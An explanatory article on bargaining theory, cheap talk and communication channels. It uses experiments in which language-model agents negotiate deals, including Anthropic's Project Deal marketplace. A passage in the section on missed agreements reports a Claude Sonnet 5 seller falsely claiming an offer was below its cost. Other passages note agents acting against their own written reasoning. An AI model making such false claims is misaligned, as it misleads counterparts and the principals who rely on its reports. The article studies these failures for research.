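# Communication channels and cooperation in bargaining between AI agents

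## Bargaining, efficient agreements and communication channels

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement decide whether to make one and on what terms. People bargain face to face, by letter and through brokers, and AI agents now bargain too. These agents are systems, mostly built on large language models, that choose messages and actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The channel is how the parties exchange messages, including what they can say, who sees it, whether the others know who said it, and whether it binds anyone.

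For one week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a small market in which such agents traded on behalf of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), its model Claude interviewed 69 employees, each for under ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's answers went into the instructions for their own Claude agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and negotiated in Slack, a workplace messaging platform. They used their principals' names and wrote in natural language with no preset protocol, and no human approved the deals. The agents closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

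Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods, and only one run counted. Two runs used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, for everybody. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and for $65 when represented by Opus. The bike sold both times, so the $27 difference was only a transfer between buyer and seller. Anthropic varied the model but not the communication channel, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have closed as many deals with bare price offers, under pseudonyms or through a broker.

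### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave bargaining theory its classical form. It considers two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, where neither can affect the other without the other's consent. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) represents this situation as a set *S* and a point *s*. Each point in *S* gives the two parties' utilities (numbers that express how strongly each prefers an outcome) under one feasible agreement, and *s* gives their utilities if they reach no agreement. The surplus is the total gain from an agreement compared with *s*.

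An agreement is efficient if no other feasible agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. It can still be unequal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine household goods without money. Under his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units of utility better off and Jack 5. If they can also pay each other, and these units measure what the goods are worth to them in money, their total gain rises from 17 to 18 when Bill keeps the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. A payment of 5 from Bill to Jack then leaves each with a gain of 9.

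Both answers come from the rule of choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no agreement. Nash derived this rule from three conditions: the parties do not settle on an agreement when another would be better for both; removing options they would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged; and a symmetrical situation has a symmetrical solution. The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). Because the set of feasible points is convex, no point in it can then have coordinates that sum to more than 2, so the whole set fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the parties and has (1, 1) on its edge. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for the square, and it remains the solution when the options outside the original set are removed. Nash assumed highly rational bargainers of equal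 skill with full knowledge of each other's preferences, so his solution is better as a benchmark than as a prediction of what agents will do.

### Measuring an outcome

Suppose a seller has a cost of 40 and a buyer values the good at 80. These are their reservation prices, the lowest the seller will accept and the highest the buyer will pay. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) calls the interval between them the zone of possible agreement, which is the standard term. Its width, here 40, is the surplus. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*, which always add up to 40. Every price in the zone is therefore efficient, and the price only determines how the two split the surplus. The surplus is lost only if the negotiation ends without agreement, which is called an impasse.

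The simplest measure of a set of negotiations is the agreement rate, the proportion that end in a deal. It counts every failure alike. If agents close nine deals worth 4 each and miss one worth 40, their agreement rate is 90%, but they have realised only 36 of an available 76, or 47%. That lower figure is the share of available surplus realised, and it still ignores who got the gain. For single-good bargaining, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, therefore score each deal by a normalised version of Nash's product, where *v* is the buyer's value and *c* the seller's cost:

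*W* = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

The product of the two gains is largest at the midpoint, where each side gets half of *v* − *c*, and the factor of 4 makes the score there 1. An impasse scores 0.

| Outcome (cost 40, value 80) | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus realised | Normalised Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 60 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1 |
| Deal at 75 | 35 | 5 | 100% | 0.44 |
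| Deal at 80 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last two rows show that a deal giving one side everything scores no better on the Nash product than no deal at all. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two channels. Suppose ten such pairs all agree at 75 over one channel, while over another, eight agree at 60 and two reach no deal. The first channel has higher agreement and surplus (100% against 80% on both) but a lower average Nash product (0.44 against 0.80). Agreement and the Nash product also moved in opposite directions when Erdogan and colleagues told both sides the exact cost and value, rather than only that a profitable price existed. In four-message negotiations between copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, agreement rose from 70% to 93.3%, while the average Nash product of the deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

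A principal may care only about its own gain. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) splits that gain into two factors: how often the agent closes a deal when one is possible, and what share of the surplus it takes when it does. An agent that always closes and takes 30% of the surplus gains less for its principal than one that closes 80% of the time and takes 50%, which averages 40%. In tests of 13 language-model agents against the same simulated counterparts, the frontier models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in the share they took.

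Agreement can also be the wrong outcome. If the seller's cost is 80 and the buyer's value is 40, every price leaves at least one side worse off than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues report that frontier models accept losing deals and fail to walk away when no gain is possible. Agreement rates are informative only if the experimenter separates these cases from those where a gain is possible.

### Five properties of a channel

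Channels differ most visibly in what they let the parties express. An offer-only channel carries formal proposals, acceptances and rejections, while a text channel carries free natural language, with or without formal offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) isolates this property by rerunning the same supply-chain negotiations with the verbal messages switched off and everything else unchanged.

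The number of turns determines whether either side can make a counteroffer. With a limit of two messages, one side names a price and the other can only accept or reject it, which gives the first mover great power if it knows the other side's reservation price. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments with fully informed copies of GPT-5.1, sellers who moved first took an average of 97.3% of the gain in the deals they made under a two-message limit, and 74.5% under a six-message limit.

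Channels also differ in whether the receiver knows who is writing. On an anonymous channel, nobody can link a sender to a known identity or to past behaviour, so an agent that keeps the same pseudonym across deals is only partly anonymous. Reputation depends on that link. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue for unique agent identifiers because these would make reputation systems possible among agents.

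Messages may pass directly between the parties or through a third party, who may filter them, combine them or propose terms. Erdogan and colleagues tried using a mediator, a third copy of the same model, which proposed a trade that each side privately accepted or refused. They point out that, besides changing the route, this introduced an agent with a different objective from the bargainers and meant the bargainers could no longer talk to each other.

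Most practical channels carry both binding and non-binding messages. In Bergemann and colleagues' setup, agents make binding offers with one software command and send non-binding messages with another, because a price mentioned in ordinary dialogue may be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and nobody can reliably tell which. Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified.

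Two of the settings already described compare as follows.

| Property | Anthropic's marketplace | Single-good bargaining in Erdogan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties can express | Free text | A price, acceptance or rejection, plus free text |
| Turns | Agents called on in random order | Two, four or six messages; the last can only accept or reject |
| Identity | Agents carry their principals' names | "One other agent", known only as buyer or seller |
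| Route | Direct, in a shared Slack channel | Direct, between two agents |
| Binding force | Confirmed deals stand without human approval | Acceptance executes the standing offer; the text binds nobody |

"Text-only", "anonymous" and "direct" therefore describe separate properties of a channel. "Text-only" describes what the parties can express (as opposed to bare offers between AI agents, or to voice and video between people), "anonymous" describes what they know of each other's identity, and "direct" describes the route. A channel can have all three properties, as when two strangers bargain in a chat window under throwaway names. Anthropic's market was direct and ran on text, but it was not anonymous. A researcher who found more agreement over an "anonymous" channel than over a "text-only" one could not tell what caused the difference without knowing that the other properties stayed fixed.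 Even with two settings for each property, there are 32 possible channels, and no experiment described so far covers more than a few of them.

### Why parties miss agreements that would benefit both

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome that leaves parties with partly opposed interests worse off than an efficient agreement would have. Most of the conflicts that matter for communication channels result from private information, failure to coordinate or inability to commit.

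Private information causes losses even between capable bargainers. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer whose private value is 50 or 80 with equal probability. Asking 50 guarantees a sale and a gain of 10, while asking 80 succeeds half the time and gains the seller 20 on average. A self-interested seller therefore asks 80, and half the time the pair miss a trade that would have gained them 10 in total. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under general conditions, no voluntary and self-financing procedure removes all such losses. Hammond and colleagues conclude that more capable AI may not solve the problem by default, since it comes from incentives.

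Talk may not help, because the parties can misstate what they know. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6 and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4. The seller falsely wrote that an offer of 25 was below its cost, held out for more and finally rejected 26, although both would have gained at that price. They caution that the example does not show that the seller meant to deceive the buyer, or that the claim changed the buyer's behaviour.

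Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict, because several agreements may be good for everyone and each agent may aim for a different one. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving conventions, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. Even cheap talk should be enough to prevent this failure, if there is time for it, because one driver can announce a side and the other can follow, and neither has a reason to lie.

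Even when the parties know everything and agree on the terms, they may not dare to act on them if they cannot commit. Suppose the buyer must pay 60 today and the seller delivers next week, when somebody else may offer 70. If nothing holds the seller to the deal, a careful buyer will not pay. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and call it credible when others believe it. They also warn that the ability to commit makes threats credible, so a channel that carries binding promises may enable extortion as well as trade.

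### AI agents and AI developers as bargainers

Frontier AI developers also face a bargaining problem. Each might accept a safety commitment if its rivals did too, agreeing to test, secure, slow or withhold a model under stated conditions. The three obstacles affect them too, but evidence from AI agents needs adjustment before it can be applied to developers.

Software can do things that organisations cannot. Hammond and colleagues note that one agent could in theory read another's code, or run a copy of it beforehand to see how it will behave, but that such mutual transparency has yet to find practical applications. An agent could also commit itself to erasing what it learns in a negotiation, whereas people and organisations cannot forget at will. Agents also have unusual weaknesses. In 13 of the negotiations that Erdogan and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price at which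 it would have lost money, and in 11 of those it had recommended rejecting the offer in its written reasoning.

Agents are also far easier to study because they can be copied. Anthropic could run one market four times with the same goods and instructions, and a researcher could do the same across a dozen channels, but nobody can rerun a negotiation between developers. Developers are few and know one another, so anonymity would be hard to maintain, and their stakes have no obvious reservation price. A developer's promise to withhold a model also has to be kept for months, largely out of the other side's sight, whereas the sale of a second-hand bike is over once the goods change hands.

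## What unenforceable messages can achieve in theory

A developer's promise to withhold a model is cheap talk if rivals can neither enforce nor check it. So is a selling agent's claim that an offer is below its cost. Such a message affects the two parties' payoffs only through how the listener acts on it, so it matters only if the listener has reason to believe it, which depends on the speaker's incentives. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) therefore rejects both the view among some economists that these messages are worthless because nothing stops a speaker from lying, and the assumption among others that they lead the parties to the best stable outcome.

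### When a listener has reason to believe a message

In Farrell and Rabin's example, the company Rayco can give Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one, but only she knows her ability. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability even if hers were low, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Sally's claim to have high ability is self-signalling in the first case but not in the second.

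A listener may ignore even an honest speaker. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she may as well speak at random, and if she speaks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and Sally's messages tell Rayco nothing. Every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie and both sides share a language, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to be believed.

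A richer language can also lead a speaker to reveal less. Suppose Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco could hire her for one task, or pay her more as a manager who chooses between them. If she names the right task first, Rayco gains 5 and she gains 2, while if she becomes manager they gain 3 each. If she can send only "task 1" or "task 2", Rayco will read either message as an answer, and she does best to answer truthfully. With free text she can decline to say until Rayco hires her as manager, and Farrell and Rabin expect her to do so, which would reduce the total gain from 7 to 6.

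### Private information about price

A seller almost always gains if the buyer believes that her cost is higher than it is, and a buyer gains by seeming less interested. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no bargaining procedure fully solves this problem. The theorem covers a risk-neutral seller and a risk-neutral buyer bargaining over one indivisible object. Each knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known interval that overlaps the other's. Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, each party expects not to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

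The theorem covers every channel because of the revelation principle. If both sides play an equilibrium of a bargaining game, even one with hours of conversation, a coordinator could replace the game by privately asking each side for its valuation, working out what that side would have said and offered, and imposing the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had a different valuation, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Any limit on what procedures with honest reports can achieve therefore applies to all procedures.

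Suppose the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The value exceeds the cost half the time, by 1/3 on average, so the maximum expected gain from trade is 1/6. If every worthwhile trade took place, a buyer with value *v* would trade with probability *v*. A buyer who slightly understated their value would get the expected gain of a buyer with that lower value, plus the difference between the two values each time they traded. Buyers will therefore be honest only if their expected gain rises with value at a rate equal to the probability of trade. That makes a buyer's expected gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers must also expect 1/6 on average for the same reason. Honesty on both sides thus requires total gains of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

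Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a procedure for this case. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.7, the seller asks 0.45, the buyer bids 0.55, and they trade at 0.50. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks about 0.52 and the buyer bids about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 0.2.

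The parties trade when the bid is at least the ask, which happens only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The gap *d* between value and cost has density 1 − *d* for positive gaps, so the expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1. This is 9/64, about 84% of the maximum. The parties miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gain, because the missed trades are the ones worth least. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game yields a larger expected gain in this case.

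A broker cannot overcome the limit without paying a subsidy, and one that maximises its own profit reduces the gain further. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a broker lets the parties trade only if the gap is at least 1/2, which lowers the gain to 1/12, half the maximum.

The size of the loss depends on how much the good might be worth to each side. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best feasible procedure keeps at least half of the maximum expected gain for any pair of independent distributions of valuations, and that no higher guarantee is possible. If only a few valuations are possible, there may be no loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, where a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Their theorem also assumes that an extra unit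 of money is worth the same to a party however much it has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) dropped that assumption and showed that full efficiency is sometimes possible.

### What talk before the offers can add

Because the equilibrium above is the best possible for the uniform case, talking beforehand cannot raise the expected gain above 9/64. It could still help parties who would otherwise settle into a worse equilibrium. For example, if both treat 1/2 as the only acceptable price, they trade only when the cost is below 1/2 and the value is above it. Their expected gain is then 1/8, or 75% of what they would gain by trading whenever the value exceeds the cost. In another equilibrium, the seller always asks 1, the buyer always bids 0, and they never trade.

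Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed that talk before the offers can change the outcome by affecting whether serious bargaining follows. A buyer who admits to being keen will probably face a higher price but makes the seller more likely to bargain at all. A buyer who values the good highly loses more if the talks end, so is more willing to accept the higher price. A claim to be keen can therefore be informative even though nobody can check it. The theorem still applies, because the procedures it covers include any conversation before the offers.

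Even this benefit disappears if only the seller names a price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, proved that when the seller posts a price for a single good, talking beforehand can't raise either side's expected gain. In their example, the buyer's value is $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%, and the seller's cost is $40 or $0, with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Without talk, the seller asks $50 whatever her cost, and the expected total gain is $14.40.

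The buyer could propose to say "A" if his value is $100 or $10 and "B" if it is $50. After "A", the seller's best price is $100 if her cost is $40 and $10 if her cost is $0. After "B", it is $50. If the buyer kept to this code, both sides would be better off, their expected combined gain would rise to $18.30, and every worthwhile trade would happen. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and expects to gain $24 by saying "A". The seller foresees this and ignores his message. An enforcer, or the prospect of repeated dealings, could make the code work.

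Talk becomes more useful when there is more to discuss than one price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a dealer who has one car, either red or blue, which costs her $30. Customers are equally likely to prefer either colour. Half are sticklers, who value a car at $40 in their preferred colour and at nothing in the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who value it at $48 in their preferred colour and $46 in the other. Without communication, the dealer asks $46 and sells only to enthusiasts. If customers name their preferred colour before they learn which colour she has, she asks $40 when the car matches and $46 when it does not. Her expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected gain rises from $0.50 to $2. Customers gain nothing by lying about colour, because an enthusiast expects to gain $4 either way and a stickler nothing.

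They found similar possibilities with several goods, several units of one good and repeated trades, although talk does not always benefit both sides in these settings. Aumann and Hart (2003) showed in *Long Cheap Talk* that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

Between Sally's two cases, in which she has either no reason to lie or every reason, lie the many situations in which a speaker wants to exaggerate a little. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. They showed that the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands.)

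Suppose a branch office knows how much stock it needs, a number *t* equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Head office wants to send exactly *t*, while the branch wants *t* + *b*, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount sent and the amount it wants. The branch cannot credibly report an exact number. If head office believed exact reports, the branch would add *b*, and if head office subtracted *b*, the branch would add more.

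Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose the branch wants *b* = 0.1 more than its true need *t*, and says "low" if *t* is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. Head office sends the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A branch that needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. A branch that needs less has no reason to exaggerate, because 0.65 is further from what it wants than 0.15 is, and a branch that needs more prefers 0.65. As *b* grows, head office can distinguish fewer intervals.

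| Extra stock the branch wants (*b*) | Most intervals it can credibly distinguish | Head office's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

This suggests that a bargaining agent's rough statements, such as "delivery matters more to us than price", may be credible when a claim about its exact reservation price would not be.

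### Promises about future actions

A promise is about what the speaker will do, so the listener must also judge whether the speaker will still want to keep it once it is believed. Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it. If two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the message is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants it to be believed only if it is true, so the other friend can safely go there.

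The message "I will cooperate" fails both tests in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-party social dilemma. Each party gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin present the dilemma as two people choosing how much effort to put into a joint project. Each cell gives Susan's payoff and then Roberto's.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
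| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan gets 1 more from low effort than from high effort, whatever Roberto does. She wants him to believe that she will choose high effort even if she won't, and his belief gives her no reason to do it. If he believes her promise, he still gets 8 from low effort and only 7 from high effort. In theory, both choose low effort whether or not they can talk.

The same promise is more credible in a stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. The game theorist Robert Aumann used these payoffs in 1990, and Artemis's are listed first.

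| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis and Calliope each do best to hunt stag if the other does. But hunting stag alone yields nothing, so Calliope should risk it only if she thinks Artemis is more than 7/8 likely to join her. Artemis's message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because, if she expects Calliope to believe it, she gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it.

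Aumann objected that the promise still conveys nothing. If Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if she doesn't, so she too wants Calliope to believe the promise. Artemis would therefore make the same promise whatever she intended. Farrell and Rabin concede that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still do much to get both hunters to hunt stag. Artemis has reason to lie only if she doubts that Calliope will believe her, since otherwise she does better to hunt stag herself. The dispute therefore depends on how much she doubts it, which the payoffs do not determine. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested Aumann's conjecture experimentally.

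Aumann's objection depends on the payoff of 8 for hunting rabbits while the other player hunts stag. If that payoff were 6, Artemis, when planning to hunt rabbits, would want Calliope to hunt rabbits too and would have no reason to lie. Two games in which each player does best to cooperate if the other does can therefore differ in how far each should trust a promise.

Repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma some of the features of a stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which suggests that both cut output to raise prices. If each firm will cut output only as long as the other does, and both care enough about future profits, each does best to keep the agreement. A firm that means to cheat still wants its rival to cut output, so Aumann's objection applies here too, unless the punishment for cheating would leave the cheat worse off than if the firms had never cooperated.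 The value of an unenforced pledge between AI developers in a race also depends on whether they are playing a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

### Disagreement over which agreement to choose

Bargainers may both want a deal and know each other's payoffs, but prefer different terms. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk improves coordination in this case but cannot make it complete, even when the conflict of interest is small.

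Suppose two firms must each choose contract A or contract B without seeing the other's choice. If both choose A, the first firm gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything. Without talk, in the equilibrium that treats the firms alike, each picks its own favourite two-thirds of the time, and they match in 44% of cases. If they first announce their choices simultaneously, follow the announcements when they agree, and otherwise choose as before, each announces its own favourite 80% of the time, and they match in 62% of cases. With more rounds of announcements, the proportion of matches approaches two-thirds but never exceeds it, because each firm holds out for its own favourite.

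If only one firm could speak, it would name its favourite contract and the other would follow. They would always choose the same contract, but the speaker would always get the larger share. Giving one side control of the channel can thus increase agreement.

### Predictions for experiments

If these arguments are right, the benefit of adding free text to a channel should depend on the incentives in each game.

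| Setting | Predicted effect of cheap talk |
|---|---|
| Coordination with the same preferences | Large; one message from one side is enough |
| Coordination with different preferences | Partial if both speak; complete, but unequal, if one does |
| Stag hunt | Disputed: none for Aumann, considerable for Farrell and Rabin |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | None |
| One good at a price posted by the seller | None |
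| Several goods or features | Possible gains, sometimes for both sides |

A rise in cooperation in a one-shot dilemma would contradict the theory only if the parties cared about nothing but the stated payoffs. Farrell and Rabin note that people often play this game as if each wants to cooperate if the other does, and with those preferences it is a coordination game.

When talk fails, commitment or verification can help in theory. A commitment changes what the speaker will want to do later. For example, Susan could make a binding promise to pay Roberto 2 if she slacks. Slacking would then give her 6 if he works and 4 if he doesn't, less than the 7 and 5 she gets by working. Verification limits what the speaker can say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which parties can withhold information but not lie. In those models,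 a seller who can prove that her goods are excellent will do so. Buyers therefore assume that a silent seller's goods are worse, which gives the next-best seller a reason to offer proof too.

### Where language models may depart from the theory

The theory assumes that parties know their own payoffs, pursue nothing else, lie whenever lying benefits them and expect others to do the same. The price models also assume that both sides know how likely each possible cost and value is, but a principal's instructions may not give an agent this information. A language model's actions may also not match its words, as when Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept prices it had reasoned against. Bergemann and colleagues found that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised, but perfectly rational parties would too under the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, so missed trades alone are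 not evidence of such failures.

If both agents in the uniform case reported honestly, against their self-interest, and believed each other, they could realise the full expected gain of 1/6. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who could talk gained more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit allows, and infer that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. Mistaken expectations alone may not help. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the impossibility result to a class of models in which parties need not predict each other's behaviour correctly.

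Honesty or trust on only one side mainly changes who gains. Suppose the seller in Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's example believed the buyer's code, and the buyer lied whenever his value was $50. The seller's expected profit would fall from $11.90 without talk to $7.20, and the buyer's expected gain would rise from $2.50 to $9.90. Their total would still rise, from $14.40 to $17.10, so the deception would look like an improvement in an experiment that measured only total surplus.

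## How the medium changes bargaining between people

People bargain differently in person, by telephone and in writing. The theory of cheap talk doesn't predict this, because a listener can't check a seller's claim about her cost any better across a table than on paper. The evidence on people matters because AI developers are organisations run by people, who would negotiate a safety commitment through meetings, calls and written drafts. Most ideas about how a channel affects bargaining, including those that researchers now test on AI agents, also come from research on people.

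The most influential of these ideas is media richness, which Richard Daft and Robert Lengel introduced in the 1980s in research on how organisations communicate. A rich medium carries tone of voice, facial expression and gesture as well as words, and lets people respond immediately. A meeting is richer than a telephone call, which is richer than a letter. Daft and Lengel argued that people need rich media to settle ambiguous matters, while lean media are enough for routine business. Bargaining between strangers is ambiguous because neither knows what the other wants or how far to trust them. If the idea applies to them, richer media should produce more agreements and larger joint gains.

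On a rival view, the cues that convey warmth also convey pressure and hostility. A negotiator may give way in person because refusing feels rude, or take offence at an expression that a letter would have hidden. Some people may avoid meeting altogether. A lean medium, such as letters, could therefore allow a deal that would have failed in person.

Media also differ in how much effort they take to use. Oba and Berger (2023) distinguish the modality of communication, such as speaking or typing, from the device and the channel. When people move from a meeting to a chat window, they type instead of speaking, can't see each other, and often don't know who the other person is.

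### Trust when one side knows more

In *A matter of trust*, Valley, Moag and Bazerman (1998) studied how the medium affects bargaining in Acquiring a Company, a game where theory predicts that talks will fail. In the standard version, a firm is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and only the owner knows the value. The firm is worth 50% more to the buyer, so every sale would create a gain.

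If the buyer offers 60, the owner accepts only if the firm is worth 60 or less to her. Firms sold at this price are therefore worth 30 to their owners on average and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. Any other offer also loses the buyer a quarter of the price on average, so a buyer who cannot trust anything the owner says should offer nothing. If the owner truthfully says that the firm is worth 40 to her, and the buyer believes it, they can trade at 50 and gain 10 each. But an owner whose firm is worth 20 to her would also want to say it is worth 40.

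Valley, Moag and Bazerman had people negotiate face to face, by telephone or in writing. Those who met in person reached agreement more often than those who wrote. Impasses were more common where people expected dishonesty, which they did especially when they were not face to face. The medium therefore seems to have affected agreement by affecting trust, because a buyer who expects lies is again best off offering nothing.

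A later experiment, reported in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), used Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. When the players could not talk, Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium predicted their success and failure remarkably well. When they could talk first, they gained more than any equilibrium allows, especially face to face. Pairs did this by agreeing on a single price that reflected both valuations. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 would not trade in the equilibrium without talk, but if they tell each other the truth and both name 0.5, they trade and gain 0.1 each.

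The strategy works only if people resist the temptation to misstate their valuations. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman also compared face-to-face talk, written talk and silence before sealed offers. They describe a process of disclosure and reciprocity, in which one side reveals something and the other responds in kind. People can do this in writing too, but they seem more willing to risk it face to face.

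### Adding messages to offers on eBay

Laboratory bargains are usually over small sums and finish within an hour or two. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, studied real purchases on eBay's German site, where asking prices in their sample ranged from about $1 to $1,000. A seller there could invite offers below the asking price, and either side could then accept, decline or make a counteroffer within 48 hours. Buyers and sellers could exchange only numbers until 23 May 2016, when eBay let people using the website attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer. It did not change the mobile app.

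Backus and colleagues compared how the success rate shifted among desktop buyers with how it shifted among mobile buyers over the same eight weeks. Comparing bargains with and without messages would have been misleading, because people wrote more often about expensive items, which are harder to agree on, and perhaps also to excuse a very low offer. Bargains with messages failed more often than those without. Desktop buyers already succeeded more often than mobile buyers, but that does not matter as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends did not differ detectably in the six weeks before the change.

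The sample covered 3.3 million bargains, of which 44% ended in a sale. After the change, the success rate rose by 0.46 percentage points among desktop buyers and 0.06 among mobile buyers. The difference is 0.40 points, or 0.42 after adjusting for price, product category and other factors. It is small because only about 6% of desktop bargains included a message. If the new option affected only those bargains, it raised their success rate by 7.7 points. Backus and colleagues divide this by the overall failure rate of 56% to get their main result, a 14% fall in breakdown among those who used messages.

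The estimated rise is less precise than the sample size suggests, with a margin of error from about 3 to 12 points. Since bargains with messages failed more often than average, the fall in failures relative to their own failure rate was probably somewhat smaller than 14%. On the other hand, Backus and colleagues point out that some breakdowns are efficient, and messages should not be expected to prevent those. Some pairs may also have used messages to arrange a sale outside eBay and avoid its fees, which the data would record as a failure.

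People started using messages within days, but the benefit took about four weeks to reach full size. To see whether people were learning what to write, Backus and colleagues compared how often two-word phrases appeared in each week's messages. Sellers' messages grew more like those of the tenth week, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the change was greatest among sellers who wrote often. Buyers' messages showed no such pattern, which makes sense because few buyers wrote more than once.

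The wording that sellers converged on was also associated with more sales. A message that fully matched the tenth week's phrases was about 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to lead to a sale than one that shared none. The link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Backus and colleagues compared messages from the same seller, so it may have arisen because better sellers wrote differently. The messages most typical of experienced sellers were restrained and precise, and emphasized costs a buyer might overlook, such as eBay's commission. Inexperienced sellers tended to praise the product or write more effusively.

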